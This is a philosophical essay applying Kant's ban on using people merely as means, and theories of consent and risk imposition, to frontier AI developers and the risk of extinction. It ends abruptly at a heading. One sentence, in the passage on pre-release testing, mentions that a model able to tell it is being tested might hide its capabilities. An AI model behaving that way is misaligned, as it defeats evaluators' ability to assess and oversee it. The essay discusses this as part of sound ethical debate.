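# Kant's ban on using people merely as means, and the consent tests drawn from it, applied to the risk of an AI catastrophe

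## The risk, Kant's formula and the kinds of consent

The formula of humanity, a principle in the moral philosophy of Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), forbids using people merely as means. Philosophers often use consent to judge whether someone has broken it, asking whether the people affected agreed, could have agreed, or would have had good reason to agree. The principle bears on a current dispute about AI, because a handful of companies are building systems that some of their own staff say could kill everyone, and almost nobody who would die has had a say in whether to build them.

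On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI systems). He had spent three years training models there and at its rival OpenAI. In posts that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that his colleagues at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they race to get there first. He also objected to who makes the decision, writing that a gamble like this "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the chat program its staff use.

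Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people) do what its builders intend. Both men were talking about systems that do not exist yet. Hubinger called the risk from present models low, and Coxon told CNN that there is no risk of extinction "right now", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. They fear AI that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Developers are therefore already taking the gamble Coxon describes by continuing to build towards such systems.

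### What the stated probabilities are worth

Other insiders have given figures, though for different events and periods. NDTV reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10 to 25%, a phrase that need not mean extinction. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026, put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Inc. Russia reports that he called these personal judgements. In November he said dangerous changes might come within six to twelve months. On 23 October Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told a summit that the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years was one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

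These are the views of people who chose to speak. A larger group, the 1,489 respondents to a survey by the research group AI Impacts, put the chance of human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power at a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. But only about a tenth of those approached answered, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Worried people may have been more likely to reply.

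Forecasting specialists give much lower estimates. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an unusually good record of prediction, put it at 0.38%. In a newer project, AI systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, according to Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*. Harford also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped invent modern neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" and then said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

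The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop that last thought into an argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology in 2024. An insurer can justify a probability by pointing to past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI, or of anything similar enough to count. An astronomer can justify a probability for asteroid strikes with a physical model that relates the size of an impact to its frequency, but nobody has such a model for AI. Forecasters of AI catastrophe are left with personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor say these forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

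A good track record would not help either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and a second who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so greatly overstates rare dangers. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first is better. They reposted the essay on AI as Normal Technology in autumn 2026 under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and in a new introduction called today's estimates "no more rigorous" than those of 2024.

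Ajeya Cotra, who is herself worried about the risk, concedes a good deal to them. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court that excludes good evidence so that everyone can accept its findings. This causes delay, so a fear can be well founded long before anyone can establish it to that standard. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and by Cotra's reckoning a scientific consensus took about eighty more years.

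The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor. She calls the claim that AI will probably outsmart people by 2030 "completely baseless", because nobody can say which operations a machine would have to carry out to build something smarter than us. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, answered on 7 November that her argument would rule out forecasting any invention, since anyone who could specify the invention in that detail would already know how to make it. Häggström's argument is stronger, but it shows only that the forecast is allowed, not that it is right.

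Some also suspect that the warnings are advertising. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI prepare to list their shares, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. This motive seems unlikely in Coxon's case, because he left two months before his equity would have vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It is harder to rule out for people who still hold shares.

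Narayanan and Kapoor give good reason to doubt the precision of these figures. Anyone who wants to base a policy on 10% of eight billion lives should worry about where the 10% came from. But the same doubt applies to very low estimates, such as one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor are also arguing about public policy. They hold that a state needs reasons its citizens can accept before it restricts anyone's freedom, and they allow that forecasts may be useful to companies. Kant's principle applies to whoever is acting, so a developer who sincerely believes that his work has a one-in-ten chance of killing his neighbours cannot excuse himself by saying that the belief is unscientific.

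Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, shares the moral complaint without relying on the forecasts, which she thinks are guesses. She doubts the predictions of doom. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), she objects that the people who carry most of the risk don't make the decisions, and compares the executives to bankers before the crash of 2008, "gambling with other people's lives more than their own".

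### The formula and its two commands

Kant published the formula in 1785 in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (cited as 4:429, the volume and page in the standard German edition). It requires each of us to treat humanity, "whether in your own person or in the person of any other ...".

Kant's formula contains two commands, and an agent can obey one while breaking the other. The first prohibits treating people merely as means, and Kant considers it absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* illustrates it with a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting the organs out of one unwilling person. Kantians say she must not, no matter how many lives it would save. The second command, to treat people always also as ends, rules out more. On Kant's view, someone who shows contempt for a stranger wrongs him even without using him for anything. Kant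 does not discuss risky technology, so any application of his formula to AI is a reconstruction. On this reconstruction, a developer who could prove that he uses nobody merely as a means would still have to show that he treats the people he endangers as ends.

Using someone is not in itself wrong. A passenger, for example, uses a bus driver to get across town. On the account that the encyclopedia develops most fully, I use you when I do something to or with you in pursuit of my end and intend your presence or participation to help bring it about. Any wrong must therefore depend on what the word "merely" adds, and philosophers disagree about what that is. They also disagree about whether an agent uses people whom he endangers only as a side effect, which he foresees but neither aims at nor relies on.

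### The false promise

Kant says little about what "merely" means. Most later accounts start from one passage (4:429–430), in which a man borrows money on a promise to repay that he doesn't intend to keep. Kant says that the lender "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him", and therefore cannot "himself contain the end of this action", meaning that he cannot share the borrower's goal. Agreement and goal-sharing are different tests, although Kant treats them as if one settled the other. Goal-sharing alone can be read in at least three ways.

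Kant presumably means the borrower's goal of getting the money and never paying it back. The borrower may also have a further goal that the lender could happily share, such as curing cancer, the encyclopedia's example. If a shared ultimate goal were enough, nearly anyone with a good cause would pass, including a developer who hopes that AI will end disease.

Perhaps, then, it is logically impossible for the lender to share the goal, since handing over money without expecting it back is a gift, not a loan. But a standard of logical impossibility would not rule out mugging, because it is logically possible, though unlikely, that the victim already wants the mugger to have the $100.

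Christine Korsgaard, an American Kantian, instead holds that the borrower's lie is wrong because it stops the lender from *choosing* whether to contribute. This test rules out mugging, but it may rule out too much. Suppose some lost hikers follow a stranger down a mountain and stay out of sight because they are embarrassed. They too stop him from choosing whether to help them, but it is hard to see how they wrong him. One could add that the person must have a right to the choice, but the test would then depend on a theory of rights, which Kant's remark does not supply.

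Or the lender cannot share the goal because sharing it would be irrational. He needs the money for rent, and he cannot sensibly aim both to pay his rent and to support a plan that leaves him without the money.

All of these readings fit the borrower, who means to keep the money, better than they fit someone who creates a danger. No frontier developer means to kill anyone, so extinction is not a goal that the public could share or refuse to share. The idea of agreement is easier to apply to risk, because people accept and refuse risks all the time. But the phrase "cannot possibly agree" leaves open what sort of agreement counts.

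### Four kinds of consent

Suppose Ben wants to drive his flatmate Ana's car over an icy mountain pass tonight, and he might wreck it.

Ana gives *actual consent* when she agrees, knowing what Ben proposes and free to refuse. If he tells her about the ice and she says yes, he has her consent. If he says he is only going to the shops, her agreement does not cover the pass.

*Possible consent* is a condition that the British philosopher Onora O'Neill drew from Kant. To satisfy it, Ana must be in a position to agree or refuse, so that her refusal would stop the trip. Ben meets the condition if he messages her and waits for her answer, but not if he takes the keys while she sleeps, even if we can imagine her saying yes.

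Derek Parfit defended the condition of *rational consent*, which is met if Ana would have sufficient reason to agree if she knew the relevant facts and had the choice. Suppose Ben's father is dying in a hospital across the pass, and Ana has good insurance. Then she plausibly has sufficient reason to agree, whether or not she is awake. She may also have sufficient reason to refuse, because a sufficient reason need not be decisive.

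*Hypothetical consent* is agreement that Ana has not given but would give if Ben asked her under stated conditions. It depends partly on what she is like, since a long-standing grudge against Ben might lead her to refuse even if she has every reason to agree. It also depends on the conditions, since she might answer differently if Ben woke her at three in the morning than if he asked her at breakfast.

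If Ben instead takes the keys at three in the morning and leaves a note, he has neither actual nor possible consent. He probably has rational consent, and whether he has hypothetical consent depends on the grudge. So the same drive can pass or fail depending on which kind of consent morality requires.

On one reconstruction, most people exposed to the risk from AI are in the same position as Ana when she is asleep. They have not agreed to the risk, and no ordinary person's refusal would stop a company from training its next model. It is much less clear whether they would have sufficient reason to agree, or would agree if asked.

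None of this matters if the danger is negligible. A 10% risk clearly isn't. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane or a drug. Even the superforecasters' 0.38%, multiplied by a world population of about eight billion, comes to roughly 30 million expected deaths. Someone who thinks the chance is practically zero has no reason to complain of being exposed to it. Everyone else can ask, without first agreeing on a number, whether imposing a more than negligible risk on people wrongs them, even if the catastrophe never comes.

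## The view that people endangered by a side effect are not being used

A frontier developer accused of treating the public merely as means can reply that he isn't using the public at all. Using a person merely as a means requires using her, so if the strangers he endangers play no part in his plan, Kant's ban on mere use doesn't cover what he does to them, though it may still be reckless or badly wrong. Philosophers developed the ideas behind this defence for cases such as bombers and doctors, and its application to AI is a reconstruction.

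### What it takes to use someone

Samuel Kerstein, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on treating persons as means, at first proposed a simple account, on which an agent uses another person if he intentionally does something to her to secure one of his ends. This covers the bus passenger, and also someone who punches a mugger to escape his grip.

This account of using someone covers too much. Suppose an usher at a concert sees a small child about to fall through a balcony railing and shoves a spectator aside to reach the child. She intentionally does something to the spectator for the sake of her end, but it sounds wrong to say that she uses him. He is just in her way, and she would have reached the child sooner if his seat had been empty.

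Kerstein's later account therefore also requires that the agent intend the other person's presence or participation to help. T. M. Scanlon, another American moral philosopher, had already suggested a similar condition. The usher doesn't meet Kerstein's requirement, because she only wants the spectator to be somewhere else.

Benefiting from someone is not enough to count as using them either, as Robert Nozick pointed out in the 1970s. A runner on her usual route may enjoy the singing of a stranger who happens to walk past. She is not using him, because she has done nothing to him and was not counting on him.

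The case closest to AI is a pilot who drops bombs solely to kill enemy soldiers, knowing that the blast will also hurt civilians nearby. He does nothing to the civilians intentionally, so on Kerstein's account he does not use them. A terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's will, does use them. If the civilians had left town the day before, the first pilot would fly the same mission, perhaps with relief, but the terror bomber would need another target because his plan depends on killing civilians.

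### Strangers, customers and authors

A subsistence farmer who has never been online, and whose words are in no company's training data, would still die if an AI killed everyone. But the developer would buy the same chips, train the same model and sell it to the same customers if she had never been born. He does nothing to her intentionally and gains nothing from her being in danger. Nor is she in his way, as the spectator was in the usher's. So he does not use her on either Kerstein's account or Scanlon's.

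A person's exposure to the risk would be a means only if it helped the plan succeed. It would help if a state built an uncontrollable system to frighten a rival, because the rival's population would then serve as hostages, or if a developer needed the public as test subjects. It does not help a developer who would gladly make the same product without endangering anyone.

Wendy Hall suspects that some of the warnings are marketing. Like the runner, a company that merely profits from public fear does not use people. A company that stirs up fear to raise its share price does use them, much as a politician uses voters' fear of crime to win support for spending on police. But this use doesn't depend on endangering anyone, because the company could stir up the same fear by publicizing a harmless model.

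Developers certainly use their engineers and customers. People whose writing became training data are a harder case, because the encyclopedia leaves open whether using information derived from a person counts as using the person. According to Kleingeld's *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, Kant thought that using part of someone's body counts as using the person, but a novel is not part of the novelist's body. If using the novel still counts as using the novelist, then a novelist whose books were used to train a model without her permission has a complaint about being used, even if the model is perfectly safe. Her complaint about the danger is separate, and the farmer has it too.

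Kerstein's account implies that a physician who treats a patient to save his life is using the patient, since the patient's presence contributes to the physician's end. Derek Parfit found this implausible. The account also has the odd consequence that a developer who delivers AI-designed medicine to the farmer in order to cure her is using her, while one who cares only about money and ignores her is not. Even if one accepts this, the developer uses the farmer by giving her the medicine, and the danger of extinction does nothing towards curing her.

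### How close a harm must be to count as intended

The American philosopher Warren Quinn gave what he called a vaguely Kantian answer to the question of why it should matter whether a victim plays a part in the plan if she dies either way. *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn, 1989) defends a version of the doctrine of double effect, the old principle that one may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good.

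Quinn distinguishes direct from indirect harmful agency. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and that involvement is at least part of what harms them. In indirect agency, people are harmed, but either the agent does not intend to involve them in this way or the involvement he intends does not contribute to their harm.

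Two of Quinn's cases concern doctors who don't have the resources to treat everyone with a deadly disease. One group treats the patients who are easiest to cure, so that the medicine cures more people, and the others die. Another group leaves the patients who are hardest to cure untreated to watch how the disease develops. Only the second group benefits from having untreated patients. Quinn thought that such an agent treats his victims as if they were there for his purposes, and that this makes the harm harder to justify. He judged an agent less severely for harming someone to remove an obstacle, because that agent doesn't benefit from the victim's presence.

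Quinn needed this distinction because the older one, between harms an agent intends and harms he merely foresees, has a well-known weakness. An agent can describe his intention so narrowly that the harm counts as merely foreseen. Jonathan Bennett observed that a terror bomber doesn't need the civilians to be dead, only to seem dead until the war is over. His plan would work just as well if they then turned out to be alive. Philippa Foot imagined cavers trapped by rising flood water behind a fat man stuck in the only exit, with dynamite as their means of escape. She thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they intend only to blow him to pieces and merely foresee his death.

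The obvious repair is to say that an agent also intends whatever is very close to what he literally aims at. This requires a standard for how close is close enough. If the standard is too strict, the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive", as McMahan (1994) puts it in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*. Philosophers have made many proposals, but none has clearly resolved the problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*.

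Quinn hoped to avoid the question by counting the terror bomber as a direct agent because he means to bomb *those people*, whether or not he intends their deaths. *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014) bases its defence of the doctrine on the same distinction. But Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, argue that the problem of closeness comes back. Jack wants Sam out of the library so that he can ask Mary for a date in private. He falsely tells Sam that there is music at a coffeehouse, and Sam drives off to hear it and is killed by a drunk driver. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something that served his purpose, and Sam died as a result, so Quinn's account puts Jack in the same category as the terror bomber. Quinn could require that the harm come from the same aspect of the victim's involvement that was useful to the agent. This would clear Jack, but it would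 also clear Bennett's bomber, who needed people only to seem dead.

Jack's case has a close parallel in AI. A customer pays for a subscription, the subscription helps to fund the next model, and that model kills him. Quinn's account also requires that building the model violated the customer's rights. If it did, the developer harmed him by direct agency. The farmer, who dies from the same cause, is a victim of indirect agency only. It's hard to believe that the customer has a graver complaint about his death because he bought a subscription. It's more sensible to conclude that the developer uses the customer as a source of revenue and endangers him in the same way as the farmer.

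People's exposure to a danger is much more closely tied to a developer's plan than their deaths from it. A developer who believes that his system is dangerous cannot build it without exposing people, just as Foot's cavers cannot blow up the fat man without killing him, so one might say that the developer intends the exposure. Even if he does, he isn't using anybody, because the exposure is of no use to him. The cavers aren't using the fat man either. Like the spectator, he is in the way, but that hardly settles whether they may blow him up.

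In experiments, the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. Critics who feel sure that the danger is part of the developers' plan may therefore be inferring that intention from what they already see as the companies' recklessness.

### Wronging people without using them

The argument so far shows only that the developer doesn't use the people he endangers, not that he may go ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means* likewise point out that although the pilot doesn't use the bystanders, it doesn't follow that he may drop the bombs.

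Defenders of double effect agree. They require the good to be in proportion to the harm, so a doctor may not give a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones, even if he intends only to relieve the pain. The war ethicist Michael Walzer argued that agents must also accept extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm they foresee to others. By that standard, a developer who calls the danger a side effect would have to be willing to build more slowly, or earn less, to reduce it.

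Kant's text also supports this view. He illustrates his formula with four examples, and Kleingeld stresses that he divides them into two pairs. In one pair, which includes the false promise, the agent uses someone merely as a means. In the other, the agent fails to promote humanity as an end. One example in that pair is a man who refuses to help anyone in need, and Kant explicitly denies that this man uses the needy merely as means. Kleingeld gives the example of someone who lets another person drown although he could easily save her, which wrongs her terribly but doesn't use her.

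Kleingeld also argues that English versions of the formula should say "use" where they usually say "treat", since that is closer to Kant's German. This helps the developer, because it ties the ban on mere means firmly to use. But even if one verb governs the whole formula, he still has to treat people as ends when he isn't using them, since Kant counts the man who refuses to help as violating the formula, though that man isn't using anyone.

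Some Kantians define treating someone merely as a means more broadly. Japa Pallikkathayil holds that an agent does this if he violates a person's rights or expresses a denial of her equal standing, even if he does not use her. If exposing people to a serious risk violates their rights, a developer who does so treats them merely as means on this account. But the account departs from the ordinary sense of the phrase, since ridiculing someone could also count, and it does not fit Kant's own examples, which all involve use. It seems better to say that using a person is one of several ways to wrong her.

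A case from Fischer and colleagues shows that an action can be seriously wrong even if it uses no one. A bomb is about to go off beside some valuable books in a library. The agents carry it to a table at the far end of the room, where Mary is working, and run. The books survive, but the bomb kills Mary. The agents could have warned her or put the bomb somewhere else. Fischer and colleagues say that the agents do not seem to use Mary at all, and that this is partly what makes their conduct so objectionable, because her death serves no purpose. In a second version, the agents clearly do use Mary, by sending her to fetch the bomb without telling her what it is. Fischer and colleagues find the two actions equally hard to justify. They argue against Quinn that if Kantian respect condemns both actions equally, it cannot explain why direct agency should be worse.

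A developer resembles the people who moved the bomb more than he resembles the man who refuses to help, because he creates a danger, whereas that man leaves people in one that already exists. This affects how strict his duty is. Helping others is an imperfect duty, which leaves latitude about whom to help and how much. A developer can't assume he has the same latitude just because he isn't using the people he endangers, since Kant allows none for contempt, which also need not involve use. Putting a bomb on somebody's table without considering her life looks much more like contempt than like a failure of generosity.

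Some differences between the two cases count in the developer's favour. Mary is almost certain to die, while a developer may put the chance of disaster at one in ten. The agents in Mary's case save some books and get themselves out of the room, while a developer may hope to cure diseases and expect to die with everyone else if it goes wrong. Still, Mary is entitled to ask what weight the others gave to her life when they chose where to put the bomb, and the farmer can ask the developer the same question.

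### Why a risk can wrong someone whom it never harms

By most of the insiders' own estimates, extinction probably won't happen. In that case, the farmer dies of old age without ever hearing of the companies that risked her life, and it is not obvious that anyone has wronged her.

Adar and Perry (2023) argue in *Negligence Without Harm* that exposing another person to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk wrongs that person whatever the consequences, and they want negligence law to let people sue over the risk alone. The way people ordinarily talk about morality gives their view some support. If a drunk driver narrowly misses a pedestrian and gets home safely, it makes sense for the pedestrian to say that the driver wronged *him*, and not only that she broke the law.

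Explaining why is harder. Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, tries to explain it in terms of autonomy. He draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that people are autonomous only if they have enough options from which to shape a life. Setting traps where someone might walk takes options away from her, even if she never steps on one, and Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk can do the same. He allows that not every risk does, since a trap in a remote forest makes no difference to someone who lives and works in a city.

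This is one form of the view that imposing a risk is wrong because the risk is itself a harm, which Maheshwari (2021) calls the Harm View in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, challenges this view with an example. Suppose a man points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a woman who is eating dinner and doesn't know he is there. He pulls the trigger and the gun doesn't fire. Her options are the same as before, so it's hard to say how the risk reduced her autonomy.

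A comment printed with the review adds a case involving two devices. One will kill you only if you go on sitting in your chair, and the other will kill you if you move at all. The device triggered by movement removes far more options. But if you were planning to sit there for a while anyway, the one triggered by sitting still is much more dangerous, and surely worse.

Oberdiek later wrote that people have an interest in having enough *safe* options, and he measures risk by the evidence a reasonable person would rely on. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* denies that risk measured this way harms anyone.

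Oberdiek's account fits catastrophe risk better than it fits the revolver case. The danger from the revolver is over within a second, whereas the danger from AI may last for decades, while people decide whether to have children or start long careers. If AI kills everyone, it kills the farmer whether she stays on her land or moves to the city, so she has no safe options. But because the risk is the same whatever she does, it gives her no reason to prefer one option to another, and she can still choose among all the lives that were open to her before. The loss of options doesn't seem to be her main ground for complaint.

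A simpler explanation is that the wrong lies in how the agent weighs the other person's life. The drunk driver acted as if the pedestrian's life were worth less than a taxi fare, whether or not she hit him. In a note, Oberdiek quotes the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, who holds that people who do risky things owe care to everyone they might injure, not only to those they do injure. This explanation also avoids condemning every risk, since a careful driver endangers pedestrians a little but needn't be undervaluing their lives. Any account that did condemn every risk would face the problem named in the title of *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*.

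If people endangered by a side effect are not being used, the charge against frontier developers rests on the command to treat people always also as ends. Critics can still object on that basis, because on Kant's view treating people as ends is both necessary and sufficient for treating them permissibly. The Kant scholar Allen Wood also thinks that readers make far too much of the words about mere means. But critics then have more to prove. If a developer were using people merely as means, Kant would tell him to stop, however much good he hoped to do. To show that he fails to treat them as ends, a critic has to look at whether he warns people, what he has given up to reduce the risk, and whether he would stop if he could not reduce it enough.

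## The view that the public is an unconsenting subject of an experiment

If a developer releases a system partly to find out how dangerous it is, exposing people to danger seems to serve his plan. The defence that developers don't use the people they endanger assumes that it doesn't. Researchers who run a drug trial hope that the drug will hurt nobody, but they still use the volunteers by exposing them to its risks, because they can't learn about its side effects unless someone takes it.

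For AI, the argument goes as follows:

1. Nobody can establish before release that a new kind of AI system is safe.
2. Releasing the system provides some of the missing knowledge.
3. That knowledge includes how people react to the system and how it injures them.
4. A developer who releases the system in order to learn therefore needs people to take part, so their participation is a means to his end.

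On Kerstein's account, this would count as using people. The Kantian form of the argument is a reconstruction, but Linnet Taylor, a scholar of data governance, makes a similar complaint in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, without mentioning Kant. She blames the software industry's habit of "continual beta", in which companies release unfinished programs and watch people use them. She thinks medical researchers could not treat people this way. The harms she describes are everyday ones, such as lawyers filing briefs that cite invented cases.

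### What OpenAI hopes to learn from release

Critics and developers largely agree that no test can prove a system safe before release. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that testers can try only a finite number of situations, and that people kept discovering new abilities in leading models for months after release. A model that can tell when it is being tested might also hide what it can do. Häggström concludes that developers must show that the risk is small before they release anything, and that they have so far failed to do so.

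OpenAI accepts much of the premise but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It once held back a model called GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects AI to improve gradually, so that it can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and it calls its policy of releasing systems step by step "iterative deployment". OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) explains that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and its *How we think about safety and alignment* says that "we must test systems in the real world". Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) repeats the point because use reveals behaviour that earlier tests miss.

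A company might say such things and still release its products only for the money, treating the lessons as a bonus. It would then benefit from its customers' mistakes, but that isn't enough to count as using the customers. But OpenAI says that it adopted the policy "so that we can enrich our understanding of safety and misuse", which describes a purpose. It also wants to give society time to adapt and to spread the benefits of AI, but it can have those purposes and still be using its customers, just as a passenger who takes the bus partly for the view still uses the driver.

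It's harder to show that OpenAI uses people's injuries. The doctors in Quinn's example who left patients untreated needed the disease to get worse, because otherwise they would have had nothing to observe. OpenAI would be glad if nobody got hurt. Like the drug researchers, it needs people to use its product in conditions where something could go wrong. So the argument is stronger if it claims only that developers use people's exposure to danger, not the harm itself.

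A contributor to The Hill asked readers to imagine a drug company that defended selling an unsafe drug by praising iterative deployment, and thought nobody would take that company seriously. Drug companies do learn by giving risky drugs to a few people at a time, but unlike AI developers, they must get those people's consent first and follow rules that others enforce.

### What the research codes require, and why

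Those rules began with a criminal trial at Nuremberg in 1946 and 1947, in which American judges tried 23 defendants, 20 of them doctors, for murder and torture in medical experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. Shuster (1997), in *Fifty Years Later*, describes how the Nuremberg Code grew out of the arguments in court. The defence said that experiments on cold and high altitude at Dachau had served to protect German airmen, and that the good of the state came before that of the individual. It also pointed out that American researchers had infected prisoners with malaria. Andrew Ivy, a physiologist who testified for the prosecution, replied that those prisoners had volunteered, and added that nobody may kill five people to save five hundred.

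The judges' first rule is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". She must know the hazards the researchers can reasonably expect, and she must be free from force and deceit. Their ninth rule lets her end the experiment. Shuster explains that the judges thought the traditional medical oath was not enough because a patient can trust her doctor to act in her interest, but a researcher's main aim is to test a hypothesis, whether or not the test is good for the subject. The subject therefore needs some power to protect herself.

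A developer's argument that he must release a system to learn about it closely resembles one that the Nuremberg judges considered. In *The Nuremberg Code* (1996), as reprinted by the British Medical Journal, they note that defenders of human experiments appeal to results "for the good of society" that no other method could provide. Their second rule requires such results, but they didn't let this replace consent. So a developer who proves that he can't learn what he needs in a laboratory has met only one of ten requirements, and it's doubtful that he has met even that one in full. He needs to know how dangerous his next system is mainly because he intends to build it, whereas malaria was killing people whether or not anyone studied it.

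The fifth rule forbids any experiment that the researchers have advance reason to believe will kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps," where they also serve as subjects. That exception might cover an AI developer, who would die too if AI killed everyone, but it applies only to the fifth rule. A doctor who joins his own dangerous experiment still needs the other subjects' consent. The developer's better reply is that a one-in-ten chance of death isn't clearly a reason to believe that death *will* occur. But the judges covered smaller risks in other rules, which require researchers to prepare against "even remote possibilities" of death and to keep the risk in proportion to the humanitarian importance of the problem.

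*The Belmont Report*, written by a US national commission in 1979, bases the duty to seek consent on respect for persons. It also requires researchers to choose their subjects fairly, citing the Tuskegee syphilis study as one reason. In that study, researchers observed the course of untreated syphilis in poor black men from the rural South, and withheld effective treatment so as not to interrupt the work. The report also cites hospitals where poor patients served as research subjects while the improved care went mainly to patients who could pay.

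The World Medical Association (WMA) issued the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 and has revised it several times. According to the WMA's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*, the 1975 revision introduced independent committees to review research. A committee can protect subjects from an investigator who wants the result too much to judge the danger fairly. The declaration also puts the rights and interests of subjects above the pursuit of knowledge.

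According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, writers on medical consent regularly cite Kant's formula of humanity as a basis for requiring it. But the entry also gives the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's objection that Kant linked respect to what people could possibly or rationally agree to, not to what they actually agreed to. If Wertheimer is right, a developer could break the Nuremberg Code without breaking Kant's formula. *Respect for Persons* (Millum and Bromwich, 2020) avoids relying on Kant and interprets the duty to respect people as a duty to recognise their rights. On this account, whether a release infringes a right would matter more than whether it counts as an experiment.

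### Van de Poel's conditions

Developers can object that launching a product is not research. *The Belmont Report* partly supports them. It defines research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to general knowledge, and it says that a procedure isn't research merely because it is new or untested. But it also says that any activity with an element of research should undergo review, and OpenAI's reports on what it learns from people's use of its products suggest that its launches have such an element.

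Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, thinks the concept of an experiment should be wider. His *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience operating it to readily judge its benefits and risks. Google's camera glasses were experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design isn't. On his view, a company that introduces an experimental technology is experimenting on society, even if it doesn't call this an experiment.

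Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it is often too entrenched to change. Van de Poel doubts that better forecasting can solve this, so he recommends introducing technologies gradually and correcting them along the way. OpenAI makes a similar case for iterative deployment, but van de Poel also thinks that people who run experiments on society owe their subjects something in return.

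Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who wrote a textbook on engineering ethics, proposed informed consent as the main test, with representatives agreeing on behalf of people nobody could identify. Van de Poel rejects this partly because one refusal could block a project. He also thinks the information people would need may not exist. A volunteer in a drug trial can usually read a list of possible effects, even if the probabilities are uncertain, but nobody could write such a list for an AI system that might outwit its makers.

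He therefore went through the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the main American regulation on research, and sorted their articles by the moral principle behind each one. He then asked what each requirement would mean outside a clinic, and arrived at sixteen conditions:

| Principle | Conditions for an acceptable experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way to learn about the risks; monitoring that respects privacy; ability and willingness to change or stop; containment of risks; deliberate, gradual growth; flexibility, so that society doesn't get locked in; no weakening of society's resilience |
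| Doing good | A reasonable expectation of social benefits; clear responsibilities |
| Respecting autonomy | Informed subjects; approval by democratically legitimate bodies; subjects' influence over the experiment; subjects' ability to withdraw |
| Justice | Exclusion, extra protection or special benefit for vulnerable people; fair sharing of hazards and benefits; reversible harm, or compensation if that is impossible |

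Van de Poel treats each of these conditions as an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, and he expects people to revise the list as they apply it.

Other philosophers question whether a launch is an experiment. *Editors' Overview*, which introduces a collection of papers on the subject, mentions Sven Ove Hansson's distinction between experiments and mere observation, and Peter Kroes's argument that the usual idea of experimental control doesn't fit whole social systems. These are good points about scientific method, but they do little to answer the charge that a developer is using people. A café owner who changes her menu to see what sells is using her customers to find out, even though she isn't running a controlled trial. A developer differs from her in the danger he exposes people to, and in whether they know about it.

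### Outsiders in the incidents of 2026

People who use a chatbot have at least chosen to use it, but some of the incidents of 2026 involved people who had made no such choice.

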